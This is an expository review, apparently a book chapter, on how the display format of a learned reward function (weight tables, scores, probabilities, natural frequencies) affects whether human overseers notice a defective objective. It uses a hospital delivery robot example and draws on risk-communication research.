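# How Presentation Format Affects People's Understanding of a Learned Objective

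## What a learned objective is and what an overseer must see in it

A learned objective is a goal that an AI system has acquired through training rather than one a programmer wrote out for it. Engineers usually represent it as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or outcome a number, higher for outcomes that people want more. The system then acts to get the highest total it can. Before the system is put to use, an overseer has to decide whether the rule is acceptable or needs correction. The overseer sees the objective only through some display of it, such as a table of numbers, a map, a video, or a paragraph of text. The format of the display can change what the overseer concludes even when the objective stays the same.

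Engineers let systems learn objectives because writing them by hand is harder than it looks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their case. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and the nuisance of changing lanes. Though competent drivers themselves, they did not believe they could put numbers on those trade-offs with any confidence. They assumed instead that a good driver's reward has a simple shape, a weighted sum, and tried to infer the numbers from the driving:

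R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a measured property of the outcome such as seconds of travel. Each w is the weight that multiplies it, and a negative weight marks something to avoid. This form is called the linear reward, and researchers also use it outside driving and robotics. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted a weighted sum of three aims to language models' choices of what to tell someone about, for example, a disappointing cake. The aims were being informative, being kind, and coming across as a certain sort of speaker. Not all learned objectives have this form. A reward model, the neural network that scores a chatbot's responses during training, has no short list of weights to display.

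### Learning from demonstrations and from choices

One way to get the weights is to watch an expert do the task. Abbeel and Ng's method first records how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average. It then looks for weights under which the expert outscores every behaviour found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best behaviour for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Some behaviour in the collection then does about as well as the expert, by the expert's own unknown standard. The method guarantees this performance, but the weights may still be wrong because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

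Wrong weights also come from what demonstrators fail to attend to. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but passes a laptop at varying distances, because controlling everything at once is difficult. Did the laptop not matter, or did the demonstrator neglect it? The recordings cannot settle this, and the mathematics makes the reason plain. In their model the probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to

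exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + … + βₙwₙfₙ)

where each β stands for how consistently the demonstrator attended to that feature. Weight and attention enter only as a product. If β is near zero for the laptop, every possible laptop weight fits the recordings equally well. Standard methods assume even attention to all features, so they take the scatter as a sign that the demonstrator hardly cared, and the learned weight comes out too small.

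The other common source is people's choices between two options. *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, uses these choices because people find it hard to demonstrate some things, such as the motion of a robot arm with many joints, and hard to say how many points an action deserves. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer therefore only says which of two segments of behaviour is better. Similarly, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that chatbot users can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

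To turn choices into scores, most systems use a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two options, A and B, have equal rewards, the formula gives a probability of one half that a person chooses A. This probability approaches one as A's reward rises further above B's. Training adjusts the reward function until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

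Only the difference R(A) − R(B) appears in the formula, so with a linear reward, a feature that takes the same value in both options cancels out. For example, a person's choice between two routes that pass equally close to bystanders reveals nothing about how much closeness matters. This is the pairwise version of the laptop problem, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds a user study around it. Participants answered ten pairwise queries in each of two tasks, and in one task the robot's distance from a person was poorly specified at the start.

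The second consequence is that scores have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A negative score therefore does not mean "bad". Statisticians have to impose a convention before they can estimate the scores; *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires them to sum to zero. A single score also does not give the probability that a response is correct, a misreading that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against. Getting that probability requires a separate calibration step.

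### A delivery robot with one wrong weight

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry drinks and meals along its corridors. Its staff care about three features of a trip: travel time, which runs from 60 to 120 seconds; spills, either 0 or 1; and time spent close to people, from 0 to 30 seconds. They want weights of −0.1 per second of travel, −5 per spill and −0.4 per second close to people. The robot has learned the first two weights correctly but has learned −0.05 for the third, perhaps because the demonstrators worked in nearly empty corridors.

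| Route | Travel time | Time close to people | Spills | Intended total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 s | 20 s | 0 | −15 | −8 |
| B | 110 s | 2 s | 0 | −11.8 | −11.1 |
| C | 100 s | 10 s | 1 | −19 | −15.5 |

The intended total for route A is 70 × (−0.1) + 20 × (−0.4) = −15, and the learned total is 70 × (−0.1) + 20 × (−0.05) = −8. The robot will take route A, although the staff want it to take route B, which is slower but keeps away from people.

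Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned objective almost completely reverses the intended choice. B leads A by 3.2 points under the intended objective, so someone who chooses by it picks B with probability 0.96. Under the learned objective, A leads by 3.1 points, and the probability of picking A is also 0.96. The error is also large when measured as a trade-off between travel time and time near people. The staff would accept four extra seconds of travel to spare people one second near the robot, but the learned weights allow only half a second.

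Adding 20 points to every learned total would turn −8, −11.1 and −15.5 into 12, 8.9 and 4.5. The robot would behave the same, though a reader might well find the new totals more reassuring. Doubling all the weights would also preserve the ranking, but it would double the gaps between totals and raise the 0.96 to 0.998.

The defect is easy to miss because two of the three weights are right and the third has the right sign. Both objectives also put C last, so an overseer who compares A with C, or B with C, finds that the robot agrees with the staff. Only comparing A with B reveals the defect. A format is good here if a reader who sees it notices that the robot gives too little weight to people and will go the wrong way as a result.

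### Three steps from display to judgment

To notice this, the overseer must do three things. First, they must read off the display that closeness to people has a weight of −0.05. Second, they must infer that the robot will take a quick route past people rather than a slow one around them. Third, they must compare that behaviour with what the staff wanted. An overseer can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

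Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, wrote that people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan. Later experiments support distinguishing between reading a reward function and inferring behaviour from it. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed several measures of how well a person's picture of a reward matched a machine's and found two components, one for features and weights and one for behaviour.

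*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study showing that even specialists can have trouble predicting behaviour from a reward function. Eleven people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems on rewards, chose between pairs of reward functions for a simple simulated creature that needs food and water. An expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs, with video, showed them what behaviour was wanted. When they had only the functions to compare, they picked the one that trained better behaviour 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the outcome.

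The same people reached 93% once the display included an alignment score, which measures how often a reward function ranks pairs of runs as the expert does. With the score, people no longer have to do the inference or most of the comparison themselves, so the gain is not very surprising. On the three delivery routes, the learned objective agrees with the staff on two pairs and disagrees on one, which gives a score of (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. An overseer who sees only 0.33 can tell that something is wrong, but not that it concerns people in corridors. Two of the eleven participants liked the score alone least of all the displays and complained that it lumped too much together.

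Watching the robot at work can fail in a similar way. Merker and colleagues had 12 people correct a real robot arm that had mislearned one feature. Before giving new demonstrations, participants either received no guidance, watched the arm act on its current reward, or read a sentence naming the mislearned feature. All of them knew the task's four aims from the start. Their new demonstrations improved the learned reward only after they read the sentence (by 0.021 on a normalised scale, against changes of −0.016 after watching the arm and −0.018 with no guidance). It seems that participants who knew what they wanted still could not work out which feature was wrong by watching the arm. However, the learning algorithm also gave extra credit to the named feature in the sentence condition, so part of the gain came from the algorithm. The sentence also always named the right feature, which a real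 system would not always do.

The comparison with what people want can also go wrong, and the best-documented cases are reward functions that engineers wrote by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, examined published rewards for self-driving cars. For nine of them, it was possible to compare the total reward for a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. The paper also calculated how often a car could crash before each function would rate driving no better than staying parked. By this measure, none of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American teenager. The engineers had chosen these weights themselves and could read every one. Some may have kept collision penalties low on purpose, since a harsh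 penalty can teach a car in training never to move, and one of the tasks was a racing game. But being able to read the weights had plainly not prompted anyone to publish a safer function. The problem became clear when the totals were compared for two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way.

Across her experiments, Sanneman found a trade-off between showing people the complete reward function and limiting their workload, the mental effort needed to read the display. A full table supports the first step best, but it may take so much effort that the reader has too little left for the other two.

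### Why borrow from research on risk

Few studies have had people read reward functions, and the ones just described typically had eleven or twelve participants. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah knew of no comprehensive comparison of ways to explain a reward function across different kinds of task. Risk communication research, by contrast, includes decades of experiments on how patients, doctors and the public understand figures about possible harms. These people are in much the same position as an overseer. Lay people and experts alike must act on quantities they don't otherwise handle, presented in a format someone else chose.

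Unlike a risk of 4%, a reward of −8 has no fixed meaning, because its scale has no set minimum or maximum. The evidence on risk should therefore carry over best to displays that state a probability or a count, such as the 0.96 above, and less well to weights and totals. Where nobody has tested a format directly, we can use this evidence to predict how overseers will read it, but the prediction may be wrong.

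The formats open to a designer are these:

- scores, probabilities and frequencies for a single preference
- lists and charts of weights
- maps, highlights and bars that show reward case by case
- examples of behaviour
- rules and written summaries
- displays of how uncertain the learned objective is

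## How understanding of an objective is measured

In an experiment that compares formats, the choice of measure can decide which format scores best. A researcher could ask the delivery robot's overseer to recall the weight on closeness to people, to predict the robot's route, or to say whether the robot is fit for use. A table of weights would probably do best on recall and a video on prediction, but it is much less obvious which format would best help the overseer judge whether the robot is fit for use.

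The Making Numbers Meaningful project, a systematic review published in 2025, gathered 316 articles on ways of showing health probabilities to patients and other lay people. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) explain in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that the project included only studies that presented the same health numbers in at least two formats and measured the results quantitatively. It excluded studies of professionals.

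The reviewers then broke each study into findings, each of which is one comparison of formats, for one task, on one outcome. For example, a study that tests percentages, bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some of them coloured in) on recall, spotting the best treatment and choosing a treatment yields nine findings, because there are three pairwise comparisons for each of the three outcomes. Two experts rated the credibility of every finding from 1 to 10 (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*). Evidence counted as strong only if at least two credible findings pointed the same way, with few or none failing to reach significance.

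The project's main conclusion is that no format is best for every outcome or every task. This may partly reflect how finely the evidence was sorted, since a format can hardly win overall when each comparison rests on a handful of studies. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covered 53 findings and rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient. But the ranking of some formats does change with the outcome. People are more inclined to act when they see the effect of a risk factor as a relative difference, yet they calculate more accurately from absolute probabilities, so a designer's choice between the two depends on whether the goal is action or accurate calculation.

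### Tasks and outcomes

The review groups tasks by what readers must do with the numbers. Its categories come from health leaflets, but each has a rough counterpart in the hospital corridor case.

| Task | In a health leaflet | For the robot's overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Point (a single value) | Find the chance of a side effect | Read off the learned weight on closeness, −0.05 |
| Difference | Judge how much a drug lowers a risk | Compare −0.05 with the intended −0.4, or route A's total with route B's |
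| Synthesis | Weigh a drug's benefit against several harms | Combine all three weights to judge the objective as a whole |
| Time trend | Follow survival over the years | Follow the closeness weight through rounds of retraining |

An overseer's work is mostly synthesis. The overseer combines every weight with every feature to predict the robot's route, then compares that prediction with what the staff want to reach a final verdict. There is more health evidence on easier tasks. For measures of comprehension such as recall and calculation, 99 articles tested point tasks and 32 tested difference tasks.

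The outcomes that studies measure vary just as much. Ancker and colleagues distinguish finding a number in the display, remembering it, identifying the largest or smallest, placing it in a category whose boundaries the reader knows, and calculating with it. Other parts of the review cover how big a risk feels, what people intend to do, how much they trust the information, and which format they like. Placing a value in a category comes closest to accepting or rejecting an objective, but researchers have rarely measured it. It accounts for 19 of the 218 comprehension findings on point tasks, and Benda and colleagues found no study that measured it for differences.

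How far a result applies also depends on who took part in the study. Schapira (2025), in *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication*, lists patients, students, jury pools and online panels among the participants, and doubts whether a result from healthy people imagining an illness holds for someone in cancer treatment. Since the reviewers excluded professionals, their conclusions apply more naturally to a ward manager who oversees the robot than to the engineer who trained it.

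### Measures built for reward functions

In 2021 Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests for people who have just seen an explanation of a robot's reward function. In the two tests on features, people either describe in their own words how the robot decides, or pick the relevant features from a longer list and weight them. In the two on behaviour, they either choose the run the robot would prefer or produce the best run themselves. Each test compares people's responses with the robot's own objective. In the hospital, someone who fully understood that objective would report that closeness to people has little weight, even if the staff want it to have more.

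Later work uses a simpler feature test called feature ranking. In Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, participants put features in order of importance. The researchers turned each person's order into pairs ("spills outrank travel time") and compared the pairs with those from the true weights:

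feature ranking = pairs in both lists / distinct pairs in either list

An overseer who misses the defect and assumes that the robot learned what the staff intended would rank the features by weight as spills (5), closeness (0.4), then travel time (0.1). The learned objective ranks them as spills (5), travel time (0.1), then closeness (0.05). Both rankings put spills above the other two features, but they disagree about the order of closeness and travel time. They therefore share two of four distinct ordered pairs, for a score of 2/4 = 0.5. This is only slightly above 0.4, the average score for ordering three features at random.

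"Importance" is also ambiguous when features come in different units, because a weight per second and a weight per spill are not directly comparable. The most a feature can change the total is its swing, which is its weight multiplied by the range it covers in practice. In the learned objective, travel time can change the total by 6 points (60 seconds at 0.1), a spill by 5, and closeness by only 1.5. An overseer who understood all this perfectly might rank travel time first and would then score 0.5, the same as the overseer who missed the defect. If the researcher builds the answer key from swings instead, this overseer scores 1 and the one who missed the defect scores 0.2. Sanneman and colleagues avoided the problem because their participants ranked items whose rewards were all on one scale.

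Choosing the preferred run is easier to score because the result is the share of correct choices. The overseer who assumes the intended weights expects the robot to prefer B to A, which is wrong, and to prefer both to C, which is right. If the researcher asks about all three pairs, that overseer scores 0.67. If the researcher asks only about A and C, the same overseer gets a perfect score. Sanneman and Shah planned to have an algorithm select the pairs whose answers would be most informative. Without a step like this, a test may consist largely of pairs that nobody could get wrong.

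For the measure called best demonstration, people plan the run that they think would earn the robot the most reward. The researcher then scores that run with the robot's actual reward function:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best) − R(human)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

Under the learned objective, route A is best with −8 and route C is worst with −15.5. Our overseer picks route B, which earns −11.1. The shortfall is 3.1 points out of a possible 7.5, so the score is 1 − 3.1/7.5 = 0.59.

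The 2021 version of this formula left out the worst run and divided the shortfall by R(best) alone. For the robot, that gives 1 − 3.1/(−8) = 1.39, so a wrong route would score higher than a perfect answer. Adding 20 points to every total would lower the old score to 0.74, even though nothing about the robot has changed. The newer formula gives 0.59 either way because the added constant cancels.

The score still depends on which run is the worst. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth route that takes 120 seconds, spends 30 of them close to people and ends in a spill. Its learned total is −18.5, and the overseer's unchanged choice of B now scores 0.70. This makes scores from different tasks hard to compare, but two formats tested on the same task can be compared fairly.

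A person can also get a full score with a poor grasp of the weights. On the original three routes, anyone who believes the closeness weight is between 0 and −0.22 will choose route A and score 1. Someone who thinks it is −0.2, four times its real size, therefore scores the same as someone who knows it exactly. This gap in the overseer's understanding is harmless if the robot only ever travels these three routes, but much riskier if it moves to a busier ward.

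### Two kinds of understanding

Feature and behaviour measures can diverge in theory, and they also diverge when people are tested. Sanneman and Shah (2023) tested such measures in an experiment in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*. The two components that Sanneman reported, feature understanding and behaviour understanding, came from a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of measures on which the same people tend to do well or badly. A single ability would have produced only one group.

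In their 2024 experiments, Sanneman and colleagues showed people simplified heat maps of a reward function, with one to eight regions. Some maps grouped items with similar rewards, while others grouped items in ways that hid the rewards. The researchers measured the resulting error, which they called distortion, as the average squared gap between the true reward and the best guess the map allows. In one survey, completed by 51 people, the map showed a five-by-five grid that participants had to cross. In another, with 47 people, the map showed which colours were valuable, and participants had to plan a path that collected valuable samples.

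On the grid, people did worse on both measures as distortion rose. With randomly placed rewards, the correlation with distortion was −0.83 for feature ranking and −0.68 for best demonstration. In the colour task, feature ranking scores also fell as distortion rose (−0.47 and −0.40 for the two reward functions), but best demonstration was not significantly related to distortion. The paper's explanation is that the colour maps were more complicated to read. Participants also had to match each sample to a colour on the map before they could plan, which may have made the task hard enough to outweigh the benefit of a better map. If the researchers had measured only feature ranking, they would have concluded that less distorted maps helped in both tasks.

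Raw scores on different measures are not directly comparable, even where the measures rise and fall together. For a grid map with no distortion, the fitted model predicts a score of about 0.35 on feature ranking and about 1 on best demonstration. These scores do not show that people understood behaviour three times as well as features.

### Accepting or rejecting an objective

An overseer could score 1 on all of these tests and still approve the robot, because none of them requires comparing its learned objective with what the staff want. To test that comparison, a researcher has to ask the overseer for a verdict and needs a standard for which verdicts are right. Shi and Knox (2026) provide one in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, where they define a human-aligned reward function as one that keeps to a given preference ordering over runs. The robot's learned objective fails this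 standard because it ranks A above B. The standard is strict, since an objective that orders thousands of pairs correctly still fails if it reverses one. A researcher who wants to allow trivial reversals should specify which ones before the experiment starts.

The percentage of correct verdicts, the obvious summary once the right answers are fixed, can be very misleading. Suppose three overseers each judge the same 100 learned objectives, 20 of which are defective.

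| Overseer | Defective ones rejected, out of 20 | Sound ones accepted, out of 80 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| Uses format X | 15 | 60 | 75% |
| Uses format Y | 5 | 75 | 80% |

The overseer who approves everything has higher accuracy than the one who uses format X and catches three quarters of the defective objectives. The overseer who uses format Y also has higher accuracy than the one who uses X, despite approving 15 defective objectives instead of 5. Y may just look reassuring and make people more likely to approve. Because most of the objectives are sound, a tendency to approve raises accuracy. If half of them were defective and the overseers approved sound and defective objectives at the same rates as before, accuracy would be 75% with X, 59% with Y and 50% for the overseer who approves everything.

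Using two separate rates avoids the problem. The hit rate is the share of defective objectives that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that they reject. Format X has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, while Y has rates of 25% and 6%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 50 points for X, 19 for Y, and zero for the overseer who always says yes. The better format for the hospital also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Compared with Y, X prevents ten missed defects but causes 15 more needless rejections, so it is worth using if a missed defect is more than one and a half times as harmful as a needless rejection.

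A forced choice is another way to keep a bias towards answering yes out of the results. Muslimani and colleagues asked people to pick between reward functions, so there was nothing to approve. However, an overseer with one robot usually has no second reward function to compare with the robot's own. Studies that ask for approval have to report both rates, especially because people who check written rules tend to approve them.

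### Liking a format and feeling informed

It would be much easier to ask people whether they understood. Among older studies, the best test of that shortcut is by Silva, Schrum and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They randomly assigned 286 people to eight groups, all of which answered multiple-choice questions about short stories with advice from a virtual agent. Seven groups also saw an explanation of the advice, such as a decision tree, a table of probabilities, similar past cases, or a counterfactual (here, a description of how the story would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right). The eighth group got only the advice. At the end, participants rated how understandable and useful the explanations were on 30 items.

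Ratings differed clearly between formats, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Counterfactuals had an average rating of 177 out of 210, and the table of probabilities averaged 145, significantly less than any other type of explanation. Across individuals, the ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust in the agent but only 0.15 with the number of correct answers, which means that one ranking accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The ratings were also unrelated to how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

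Even the 0.15 may overstate how closely the ratings track accuracy, because participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question. People who knew they were doing well may have rated the explanations higher for that reason. But with about 36 people per group, the study could have missed modest differences in accuracy between formats. Its accuracy figure also has the weakness described above, because the agent was right on nine of the 14 main questions, so a person who always agreed with it would have scored 64%.

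Silva and colleagues studied explanations of single answers, so their result supports only a prediction about learned objectives. Overseers will probably rate a fluent written summary above a table of weights, but the ratings will be weak evidence of which format helps them catch a defect. Muslimani and colleagues asked participants to vote on which display had most improved their understanding, but also recorded the participants' actual choices, and only the choices can show whether a display worked.

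Workload can be measured by asking people, because how demanding a display feels is part of what the researcher wants to know. Sanneman and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a set of six questions that people answer after a task. On the grid with random rewards, people reported more workload as the maps grew more detailed, with a correlation of 0.53. When neighbouring squares had similar rewards, the correlation was only 0.23 and not significant. How much workload extra detail adds thus seems to depend partly on whether the objective has a pattern that people can take in at a glance.

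## Scores, probabilities and frequencies for a single preference

An overseer can check a learned objective one preference at a time. For example, the delivery robot prefers a quick route that passes close to people (route A) to a slower one that keeps away from them (route B). An engineer can report such a preference in at least five ways, each of which leaves something out.

| Display | Example | What it leaves out |
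|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | A scores −8 and B scores −11.1 | A zero point and a unit |
| Score difference | A leads by 3.1 points | What a point is worth |
| Probability | The chance that A is preferred is 0.96 | Who is choosing, and how far apart the routes are |
| Win rate | The objective prefers the new routes to the old ones on 96% of test trips | How big each win is, and which trips make up the other 4% |
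| Count | Out of 100 choices between A and B, 96 go to A | How far apart the routes are |

The score difference is better than the raw scores because it stays the same when a constant is added to every total. It still has no unit, but if the reward is linear, an engineer can convert the points into a familiar feature such as travel time. At 0.1 points per second, a lead of 3.1 points equals 31 seconds of travel, so the robot would still take route A if A took 30 seconds longer. Hospital staff can immediately disagree with that statement, which is much harder to do with "3.1 points". Engineers can't do this conversion for a reward model because it has no list of weights.

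Probabilities have a familiar scale, but large score leads of different sizes all give probabilities close to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 6.2 points gives a probability of 0.998, and a lead of 10 points gives 0.99995. Few readers would guess from these probabilities that the second lead is more than 50% larger than the first.

A win rate is an average over many pairs. Suppose a robot's new routes have a 75% win rate over its old ones under a learned objective. The new route might have a 75% chance of winning on every trip, or it might always win on three quarters of the trips and never on the rest. In the second case, the trips where the old route wins could all run through the most crowded ward, and the overseer would want to know that.

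The count contains the same information as the probability. Its advantage is that "96 out of 100" is incomplete until the writer says what the hundred things are.

Most of the evidence on how people read scores, probabilities and frequencies comes from medicine, weather forecasting and elections, so what we say about overseers is a prediction. In the closest direct test on reward functions, Muslimani and colleagues found that adding a summary number, their alignment score, can help people, but this result doesn't show how the number should be written.

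### Misreadings of "96% preferred"

A reader could easily mistake "96% preferred" for a claim that A is much better than B. People can misread election forecasts in the same way, because a candidate with a narrow lead can have a very high chance of winning. If polls put her at 52% of the vote with a margin of error of two points, she has a 97.5% chance of winning under the usual statistical assumptions.

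*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) used a survey experiment with 4,151 respondents from a Pew Research Center panel to compare how people read a candidate's probability of winning and the equivalent projected vote share with its margin of error. About 10% of people confused the probability with a vote share, but no one mistook a vote share for a probability. The probability also made people more certain that the leader would win. In a separate game that simulated elections, participants voted less as the stated probability moved away from 50:50, but projected vote shares had no detectable effect of this kind.

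In a preference display, the lead in points corresponds to the lead in votes. The percentage depends on both how much better an option is and how reliably people choose it, so a small advantage can produce a high percentage if people choose consistently. For two routes that differ only in travel time, a weight of −0.1 per second means the quicker route must save 31 seconds to reach a probability of 0.96. If the people who trained the system had nearly always picked the quicker route, even when it saved very little, the fitted weight might be −1 per second, and saving 3.1 seconds would give the same probability.

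The election result suggests that some overseers will mistake a probability for a margin, but the 10% figure may not apply to them. Vote shares are percentages, so they are unusually easy to confuse with a chance of winning, whereas reward margins are in points. A closer parallel to the voters' error would be reading "96% preferred" as "96% of raters preferred it", which also turns a probability into a share of people.

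That reading is an error about the reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but he later found that many patients had expected trouble in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

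The same paper reports a survey of 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. The researchers asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means and offered three answers: rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and the most common answer there was 30% of the time. When people explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain.

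Familiarity does not seem to solve the problem. People who had seen such forecasts for more of their lives were more likely to choose the meteorologists' meaning, but the correlation was only 0.2. Americans had seen rain probabilities in the media since 1965, but in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn still described people confusing these probabilities with area and time.

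An overseer who reads "96% preferred" has at least three reference classes to choose from:

- **Choices:** if people like the raters chose between these two outcomes 100 times, they would pick A about 96 times.
- **Raters:** 96 of every 100 people prefer A, and the other four prefer B.
- **Prompts:** the system's answer wins on 96 of every 100 questions put to it.

A single Bradley-Terry probability has the first meaning, but readers can't tell from it whether the second is also true. Everyone might prefer A but pick the other option by mistake 4% of the time, or four people in a hundred might walk with a stick and want the robot to keep its distance every time. A model that fits one reward function to everybody's pooled choices gives 0.96 in both cases. A win rate has the third meaning, and a report that contains both a win rate and a Bradley-Terry probability may print "96%" for each.

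Confusion about the reference class made little difference to what people in the rain survey said they would do. Those who understood the forecast as a share of days would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who thought of time and 51% for those who thought of area. An overseer's next step depends more heavily on the reference class. If the system loses on 4% of prompts, someone should find those prompts and see what they have in common. If 4% of people always want the opposite, the hospital has to decide whose preference counts. If the 4% is only inconsistency in people's choices, there may be nothing to fix.

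*Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) recommends stating the reference class, as in "every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", and advises against "the annual chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The equivalent for the robot would be "in 100 choices between these two routes, we expect people like our raters to pick A 96 times". Adding that A would still win if it took 30 seconds longer would also tell the reader the margin. Both sentences are untested proposals for reward displays.

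### How many warnings are real

Percentages with different reference classes are particularly hard to combine. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 comparisons for which the staff's preference is known, and the learned objective reverses that preference in 20 of them. An automatic warning, meant to find such reversals without anyone checking the full set, flags 18 of the 20. It also flags 49 of the 980 comparisons on which the objective agrees with the staff.

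| | Reversed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An overseer who opens a flagged comparison wants to know how likely it is that the objective has really reversed the preference. Of the 67 flags, 18 mark real reversals, so the probability is 27%.

An engineer would more often report the same facts as percentages. The objective reverses 2% of comparisons, and the warning flags 90% of reversals and 5% of sound comparisons. The reader then needs Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

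P(reversed, given a flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 0.27

Many readers of the percentages will probably answer about 90%. Tubau, Colomé and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2023), in *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*, note that people who get such problems wrong often just repeat a number from the text, such as the hit rate (here 90%) or the base rate (2%). The overseer needs the share of flags that are reversals, but the hit rate is the share of reversals that get flagged. The two are easy to confuse because both involve flags and reversals. Giving the hit rate as the answer ignores how rare reversals are, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. The 5% false-alarm rate produces 49 false flags among the 980 non-reversals, nearly three times the number of real reversals flagged, even though 5% looks too small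 to matter.

The table avoids these traps because its numbers are natural frequencies, which are counts from one population followed through its subgroups. The counts already reflect how rare reversals are, so the reader only has to compare 18 with 18 + 49. Writing "2 in 100 comparisons, 90 in 100 reversals and 5 in 100 sound comparisons" would lose this benefit, because each count refers to a separate group of 100 and the reader would have to multiply by the base rate.

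Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued for natural frequencies in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. In their best-known example, 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer. Of these 10, 8 test positive on a mammogram, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or just under 8%. Participants solved 48% of the study's problems correctly with frequencies and 22% with probabilities, according to a review by Cui, Lo and Liu (2023), *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*.

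Natural frequencies also help experts. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which 16 of 24 physicians reached the right answer with natural frequencies, but only 1 of 24 did with conditional probabilities, which apply within a subgroup, such as 90% of reversals.

Later averages are lower. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of this research. The full version pooled 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. When the problems had no diagram, an average of 4% of people solved them with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, attribute part of the low success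 rate with natural frequencies to "frequency phobia", a tendency to convert the counts back into probabilities and then get stuck.

The wording of the question also matters. Tubau and colleagues gave 343 students problems about catching colds, presenting the data either as natural frequencies in a text or as icon arrays, and asked for the answer as a percentage for one person. Of the answers from the text, 9% were exactly right, compared with 48% from the icon arrays. So an overseer who reads natural frequencies in a paragraph but must enter the "probability that this flag is real" may do little better than one who reads percentages.

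The students' prior beliefs about colds also affected their answers. When the data fitted those beliefs, 59% of their numerical estimates fell on the correct side of the base rate, compared with 49% when the data contradicted them. An overseer who already trusts the system might be similarly slow to accept an audit that finds many reversals, whatever its format.

Other studies limit the claim further. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a questionnaire study of 342 students, found the benefit mainly among people who were good with numbers. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* (Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, 2024) asked instead about joint probabilities, such as the share of all comparisons that are both reversed and missed by the warning (2 of 1,000), and found no general advantage for natural frequencies. With a two-by-two table like the one above,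 people even seemed to do better when the cells held probabilities.

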